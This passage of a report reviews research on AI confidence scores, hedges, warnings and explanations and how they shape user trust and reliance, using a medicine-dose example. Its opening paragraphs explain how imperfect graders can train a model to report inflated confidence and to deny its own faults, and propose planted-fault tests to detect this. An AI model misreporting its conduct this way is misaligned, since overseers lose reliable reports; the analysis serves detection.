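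A second network would avoid the problem of shared weights. Wu and colleagues tested the critic, a network that PPO already trains to predict the reward. When they used its output as a confidence score, it had the lowest calibration error of all their methods on hard maths, at 0.061. On SimpleQA its error was 0.665, far higher than the 0.459 for the confidence numbers the model wrote itself. A separate network isn't rewarded for the answer, but it may also have learned less about unfamiliar subjects.

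Separating the report from the answer more fully can't correct a grader's mistakes. The proof that squared error rewards honesty assumes that *v* records whether the answer is correct, but in training *v* is the grader's verdict. The report that scores best is therefore the probability that the grader will accept the answer. Suppose the grader accepts every correct dose and also a fifth of the wrong ones. An answer with a 0.5 chance of being right then has a 0.6 chance of passing, and training will push the reported confidence towards 0.6. If the answer key contains the 500 mg error, a perfectly trained model will report high confidence in a dangerous dose.

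For maths, the grader is a program with the right answer, so this gap is small. For reports on conduct it may be large, because the grader often has no record of what the model did. Suppose a grader finds 30% of faults and marks a report as accurate if it matches what the grader found. A model that admits a fault gets the reward 30% of the time, and one that denies it gets the reward 70% of the time, so the reward favours denial even though the grader's instructions are all to reward accuracy. Admitting a fault earns more reward than denying it only if the grader finds more than half of the faults or accepts admissions that it can't confirm. Accepting all such admissions would reward models for inventing faults.

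A developer can test for this by planting faults that the training grader couldn't have seen. For example, the chatbot might cite a prescribing document in a hundred conversations, even though the server log shows it never opened the file. The developer then asks about the source twice, once in the reserved block and once as an ordinary follow-up question. If the chatbot admits the fault no more often in the block than in its ordinary replies, the separate reward has not produced a more honest report.

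## How separate reports affect trust and reliance

A confidence score such as "30% confident", shown under a dose of 500 mg, protects a patient only if the person who sees it acts on it, for instance by calling a pharmacist. Several recent experiments tested how displays like this change what people think of an answer, and a few also recorded what people did with the answer.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

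Trust is an attitude towards a system, such as a belief that a chatbot is usually right about medicines. Reliance is what a person does with an answer, such as accepting, checking or rejecting it. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, point out that people form trust in a system as a whole but decide whether to rely on it one task at a time.

People often confuse trust with reliance. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. One respondent said they trusted ChatGPT's information completely when a mistake would be harmless, but only 70–80% when the answer had to be right. The chance that an answer is correct doesn't change with the stakes, so this person was probably describing how readily they would rely on it.

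Reliance is appropriate when a person accepts right answers and checks or rejects wrong ones. To measure it, a researcher needs two figures: the share of right answers people accept and the share of wrong answers they accept. A good display raises the first, lowers the second, or does both.

Lower trust alone may just make people accept fewer answers, right and wrong alike. Suppose a chatbot gives ten answers, seven of them right. Accepting a right answer gains a point, and accepting a wrong one loses a point, so someone who accepts all ten earns 4 points. A warning that makes them reject half the answers at random cuts this to 2 on average, while a display that makes them reject only the three wrong answers raises it to 7. A questionnaire might record lower trust in both cases.

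Ryser and colleagues use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds a system's reliability and "undertrust" for trust that falls short of it. They asked the 187 participants who used language models how hallucinations had affected their trust. Of these, 49% reported no change, 20% a small fall and 31% a large one. These figures don't show whether the people whose trust fell a lot got better at spotting errors or just used the systems less. One of them, who learned about hallucinations from the survey, wondered about giving up ChatGPT altogether.

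### What people want from a confidence report

Warren, Eser and colleagues ran three studies at the University of Copenhagen and Meta, which has its own chatbot. They began in March 2025 by interviewing eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI weekly or daily. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, and several said they would use this to decide how much research to do themselves.

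They disagreed about what the figure meant. Some of their interpretations came up earlier, but they matter more when set beside what each would lead a reader to do with "85% confident":

- **The chance that the answer is right.** The reader treats the answer as carrying a 15% risk.
- **The share of the reply that is accurate.** The reader looks for the faulty 15% and may trust the rest completely.
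- **How closely the reply matches its source.** The reader trusts it as far as they trust the source.
- **A sign that the system has already checked.** The reader sees no need to check again.

Several people switched between meanings of the figure during one interview. A patient who sees "85%" under the 500 mg dose and takes it as proof that the dose was checked is in more danger than one who sees no figure.

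Warren and colleagues also asked the interviewees to imagine a misleading confidence report. They found low confidence in a right answer confusing but acceptable, and high confidence in a wrong answer much worse. One teenager said he would probably stop using AI if that happened.

The next study was a survey of 1,000 American adults who used chatbots at least monthly. For health advice, 79% said it was important to know that a chatbot was unsure, compared with 77% for legal matters and 42% for games and role-play. About 96% checked answers at least some of the time, usually by searching online or reading the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common methods. But most chatbots don't offer a rating and few users may think to ask, so people might still use one if they saw it.

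### Labels, percentages and bubbles

For the experiment, in June 2025, Warren and colleagues recruited 5,151 American chatbot users and showed each of them a single screenshot. It contained a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of labetalol, with a right or a wrong reply. The team randomly chose one of six displays for each person:

- No indicator
- A label under the reply giving high or low confidence
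- The same information in a more prominent chat bubble
- A percentage, 85% or 30%
- Icons for sources, with no statement of confidence
- Source icons plus wording in the reply that sounded confident or doubtful, such as a note that not all the sources agreed on the labetalol dose

People studied the screenshot for at least 30 seconds, then rated it on five-point scales. The confidence level was unrelated to whether the reply was right, so the experiment measured how much people followed the display, not whether doing so helped them.

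Ratings of perceived accuracy varied little with the stated confidence, averaging 3.77 for replies with high confidence and 3.62 for replies with low confidence. Someone who took 85% and 30% at face value and used the scale evenly would give ratings roughly 2.2 points apart. The confidence level explained less than 1% of the variation in the ratings.

People were just as poor at judging the replies themselves. They rated correct replies 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63, even though one of the wrong replies told the owner of a snake plant to water it every day. A misleading confidence label therefore influenced them about as much as whether the answer was correct.

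Differences between the displays were also small. Before people learned whether the reply was right, the plain label got the highest trust ratings, followed by source icons. The percentage got the lowest, although most interviewees had preferred percentages. Trust ratings for each display were not significantly different from those with no indicator.

That last result is easy to misread because each display's average combines people who saw high confidence with people who saw low confidence. A perfect display would raise trust in the first group and lower it in the second, so its average could be the same as with no display. The gap between the two groups is the better test, and Warren and colleagues found no significant evidence that this gap differed between displays, at least for perceived accuracy.

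The team then told people whether the reply was right and asked for new ratings. These no longer differed between displays, but were much higher for right replies than for wrong ones. Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points after a right reply and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. The display's lack of effect at this stage isn't a failure in itself, because nobody needs a confidence label for an answer they know is wrong, but it suggests that a label does little to preserve trust in a chatbot after an error.

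Across right and wrong replies combined, trust fell more among people who had seen high confidence (0.57 points) than among those who had seen low confidence (0.41 points). The effect of confidence also depended on whether the reply was right, and Warren and colleagues conclude that confident errors are especially harmful. Both falls are measured from each person's first rating, so the high-confidence group's larger fall may be partly due to a higher starting point.

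A well-calibrated confidence number avoids two problems that understating confidence could cause. A program that refers doses to a pharmacist when its confidence is below 0.9 would refer more correct doses, and patients might learn to disregard a warning that appeared so often. Understating confidence could spare a chatbot some angry users, but it would make the numbers less accurate.

People trusted the medical replies less than the others, whichever display they saw. Warren and colleagues describe confidence displays as less effective for medical questions, but in their analysis of perceived accuracy, the effect of the confidence level did not differ significantly between topics.

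The study's main limitation is that it measured trust and other opinions but not reliance. Participants rated a picture of someone else's conversation and had no opportunity to act on it, such as by taking a dose or opening a link.

### Marks on words, steps and whole answers

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) measured people's behavior. They gave eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions to each of 192 Americans, nearly all with degrees and none in medical jobs. Each question came with an answer from GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Before deciding, people could open the links in the answer or search Google in a panel beside it.

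A quarter of the participants saw only the answers. The others also saw one of three displays of the model's uncertainty:

- **Whole answer:** a bar showing one figure, which the model had stated itself.
- **Steps:** a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a figure. The model stated these figures too, and the researchers then adjusted them.
- **Words:** red shading on individual words, calculated from token probabilities and darker where the model was less certain.

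The whole-answer bar most closely resembles a confidence field. The table gives the results, including people's confidence in their own answers, measured on a five-point scale.

| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Agreed overall | Own accuracy | Confidence in own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
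| Steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

With the words shaded, people agreed with the model 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% with no display. Agreement rose by about six percentage points for both right and wrong answers. Because there were equal numbers of each, accuracy barely changed. The shading made the answers more persuasive but didn't help people tell right ones from wrong ones. Perhaps the many unshaded words reassured people.

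The diagram of steps had no clear effect on agreement, but it reduced checking. With the diagram, people opened a link for 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% with no display, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. The size of the drop in link clicking is uncertain, because another analysis in the paper gives rates with the diagram of 11.8% when the model was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, which cannot average to 31.8%.

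Villavicencio and colleagues see this fall in searches as a risk, since people may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. But the remaining searches were better targeted. People with the diagram searched about twice as often when the model was wrong (33.9%) as when it was right (15.7%), while people with no display showed no significant difference. Fewer, better-targeted searches might be an improvement, though here they didn't make people more accurate.

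The single bar made people less sure of their own answers without significantly changing how often they agreed with the model or checked it. People who saw the bar also had the lowest accuracy in the table, but none of the accuracy differences was statistically significant. With only 48 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

The results can't show that the level of detail caused any of this. The three displays differed in how much text each figure covered, but also in their appearance and in how the researchers obtained the figures. The diagram also rearranged the answer into arguments, and one person who saw it stopped checking because it seemed to summarize all the key information. A plain diagram with no figures might have had the same effect. Villavicencio and colleagues defend the differences as realistic, since each level of detail normally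 uses its own method, but the experiment still compares three displays more than it tests the effect of detail alone.

### Doubt in the wording of the answer

Hedges can also change behaviour, and their wording matters. Kim, Liao and colleagues tested this in a 2024 experiment titled "I'm Not Sure, But...". According to Villavicencio and colleagues, that first-person phrase reduced people's reliance on the model when it was wrong, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well.

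*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gives the share of cases in which people relied on an answer after various openings:

| Opening of the answer | People relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the figures are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments for each phrase. With so few judgments, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be chance, but the gap between 4% and 88% is too large to be chance.

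These effects aren't comparable with the 0.15 points in the screenshot experiment, though they look much larger. They are based on how often people relied on an answer, while the screenshot experiment averaged opinions about a detailed reply that gave people much more information. A strong reaction to a hedge also doesn't guarantee better decisions. If a model opened every answer with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", people would stop accepting its correct answers as well as its errors.

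Hedges seem to make little visible difference in everyday conversations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from two collections of real chats. A language model classified each relevant message as accepting the answer, checking it (by asking for a source, for instance) or challenging it. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation.

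Relative to accepting an answer, users were 1.10 times as likely to check it and 1.04 times as likely to challenge it when it contained a hedge. If 20 users checked an unhedged answer for every 100 who accepted it, about 22 would check a hedged answer for every 100 who accepted it. When users sought technical help, they checked hedged answers slightly more and challenged them less, which is sensible when an answer may be incomplete.

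This is a correlation, and it may understate the effect of hedges. Chatbots probably hedge more on some questions than on others, and the researchers could adjust only for broad differences such as topic and length. The records also don't show users who saw "I'm not sure" and looked up the answer in another tab.

None of these experiments compares a hedge in the answer with a separate confidence field while keeping the stated confidence and everything else the same. A designer choosing between the two would want an experiment in which, for example, one group sees "There is an 85% chance that labetalol starts at 100 mg twice a day," and another sees "Labetalol starts at 100 mg twice a day" with "85% chance of being correct" underneath. The screenshot experiment comes closest, and its confidence wording and separate displays had similar effects on perceived accuracy. But the wording always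 came with source icons, which the separate displays lacked, and it mentioned disagreement among sources, so those readers got a reason for the doubt as well as its strength.

### Reactions to a missing answer

The chat records also contain some evidence on what people do when a chatbot declines. Biswas and Lin found that when a chatbot declined at least part of a request, users were 1.83 times as likely to check the response, relative to accepting it, and 2.09 times as likely to challenge it. Among users seeking information, the figure for challenging was 2.93. If 20 of these users challenged an ordinary answer for every 100 who accepted it, about 59 would challenge a partial refusal for every 100 who accepted it.

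Some of those challenges may be justified, since models sometimes report that a question has no answer when they have only failed to find it. Others may be attempts to bypass a rule. The study can't separate these cases because it counted any language that declined a request, whether the chatbot lacked the information or a rule forbade the answer.

A test of reason codes would have to show people different reasons for the same blank answer and record what they do next. If `patient_details_missing` leads people to supply the father's age and `rule_forbids` leads them to ring a pharmacist, the codes work as intended. If people rephrase the question whatever the code, a true reason has no practical advantage over a false one. None of these studies makes that comparison, so it is reasonable to expect true reason codes to help, but there is no direct evidence that they do.

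### Warnings about the whole system

Commercial chatbots already show a very general report, the line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the screen. Zhou and colleagues tested whether a fuller warning works better. They randomly divided 500 American adults into five groups. One group saw only the standard line, and the other four read a series of cards, each describing a risk with an example from a health conversation. The risks were either general or specific to health, and half of the participants who read these cards also read cards on how language models produce such errors.

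All five groups then read the same five health conversations and answered questions about trust. Trust averaged 2.73 on a five-point scale among those who had read any of the cards, and 3.13 among those who had seen only the standard line. Describing health-specific risks lowered trust more than describing general ones. Explaining how the errors arise had no statistically clear effect.

The cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Average confidence in making that decision was 3.85 in the group with the cards and 3.97 in the group with the standard line, a difference that could be due to chance. When participants wrote about what they had learned, many mentioned being careful and verifying important information, but they rarely described what they would verify or how.

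The cards also affected some uses more than others. They weakened people's preference for chatbots over web searches when they had medical questions or wanted help living with a condition such as arthritis. For emotional companionship, people preferred the chatbot whether or not they had read the cards.

People's responses seemed to depend on how much they knew about AI. In the group with the standard line, the people who knew least about language models trusted them most and were surest of when to use them. After reading the cards, only people with more knowledge became more confident about when to use the models. But Zhou and colleagues measured this knowledge with two questions, and it was one of several characteristics they explored. The result for confidence (p = 0.001) would remain significant after correction for ten such tests, but a similar result for trust (p = 0.033) would not.

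People can be confident in a decision without making it well. Average confidence could have stayed the same even if some people improved, because those who had been overconfident may have needed to become less sure. The experiment didn't record whether anyone relied on right answers and rejected wrong ones.

A general warning would have trouble producing that result anyway, because it is the same for every answer, like a model that always reports 0.7 confidence. It can help someone decide whether to use a chatbot for medical questions, but to help them judge whether a particular dose is wrong, the report has to vary with the answer.

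### Explanations that persuade

A separate report can include an argument for the answer as well as a number. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether such arguments help people who can't solve the problem themselves in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high-school graduates difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, along with answers from DeepSeek R1, an older reasoning model. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

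One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw the model's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. False trust is the share of wrong answers among those that people judged correct.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
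| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increase false trust, but this contradicts their own figures, in which the group with no explanation had the highest false trust. The one-sided argument raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 54.2% to 58.0%, but it raised the share of right answers accepted by more, so false trust fell. A patient's safety depends on how many wrong doses are accepted, and that number can rise even when the false-trust rate falls.

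Arguments for and against helped people both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. The summary also did both, as did the full trace by a very small margin, although the paper describes arguments for and against as the only explanation that did.

People shown two-sided arguments accepted the smallest share of wrong answers, 46.9% compared with 54.2%. But each group had only 25 people, who judged about 100 wrong answers in total, so the seven-point gap could easily be chance. A designer might reasonably try showing the case against a dose beside the case for it, though this experiment doesn't establish that this works.

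People judged answers less accurately when they found the reasoning trace helpful. They judged 86.7% of those answers correct, although only half of all the answers in the study were, and their judgments were right 55.8% of the time. When they found the trace unhelpful, they judged only 35.6% of the answers correct and were right 66.7% of the time. A designer who chooses explanations by asking users which ones helped could therefore end up with the most persuasive ones.

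### Why the effects are weak

Poor calibration is the most obvious explanation, since following a wrong number can't improve decisions. It fits the medical experiment, where Villavicencio and colleagues used whatever figures the methods produced, many of them probably too high. Some participants noticed that the model's certainty didn't match the quality of its answers. But poor calibration can't explain the small effects in the screenshot experiment, where people saw only one reply and one confidence level, so they couldn't learn that the two were unrelated.

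Ambiguous labels probably had some influence there. If one person reads "85%" as the chance of being right and another reads it as the share of the reply that is accurate, their ratings will differ. But 85% is better than 30% under every interpretation in the interviews, so ambiguity alone shouldn't nearly eliminate the difference between them. Ambiguity matters more for checking, because someone who believes the system has already verified an answer won't verify it again.

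Inattention could explain more of the screenshot results than of the results from the other experiments. Participants who saw the screenshots had no use for the answer and nothing to lose by ignoring the line beneath it, and Warren and colleagues accept that this may have made the effects smaller. In the medical study, participants opened links and ran searches, and some said they double-checked when they saw a lot of red. Participants who judged exam answers were paid for each correct judgment, but still got only 54% to 60% right.

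Another possibility is that people can't tell right answers from wrong ones when both have the same level of confidence. Palod and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, using an earlier kind of AI, in which, for this reason, confidence scores didn't make people's decisions more accurate, even though they brought people's trust closer to the system's reliability.

The hypothetical Model B reported a confidence of 0.7 for each of its ten answers about drug doses and got seven right. A patient who accepts all ten answers will also be right about seven. If she rejects three at random, the error rate among the answers she keeps will, on average, be the same. To do better, she needs knowledge of her own or a reliable way to check the answers.

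The medical experiment's yes-or-no questions made the problem worse, because rejecting a "yes" meant answering "no". If the model was 60% confident in "yes", "no" had a 40% chance of being right, so agreeing was still the better choice. A confidence figure should change the answer only when it falls below 50%, which an overconfident model seldom reports. Above that level, it can help only by prompting people to check the answer, and Villavicencio and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that search engines couldn't readily answer. One participant checked carefully and felt very sure of their answers, but got half of them wrong.

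Poor calibration and the lack of a dependable check are therefore the most likely reasons that accuracy stayed flat in that experiment, while inattention better explains the small shifts in opinion about screenshots. The woman asking about labetalol is in a better position than most of these participants, because a leaflet or a pharmacist can settle the question. A confidence of 0.3 could help her more than the experiments suggest, if she takes it as a reason to check. To test this, researchers would have to give people well-calibrated figures that vary from answer to answer, let them take extra time to consult a reliable source, and count how many wrong doses they still accept.
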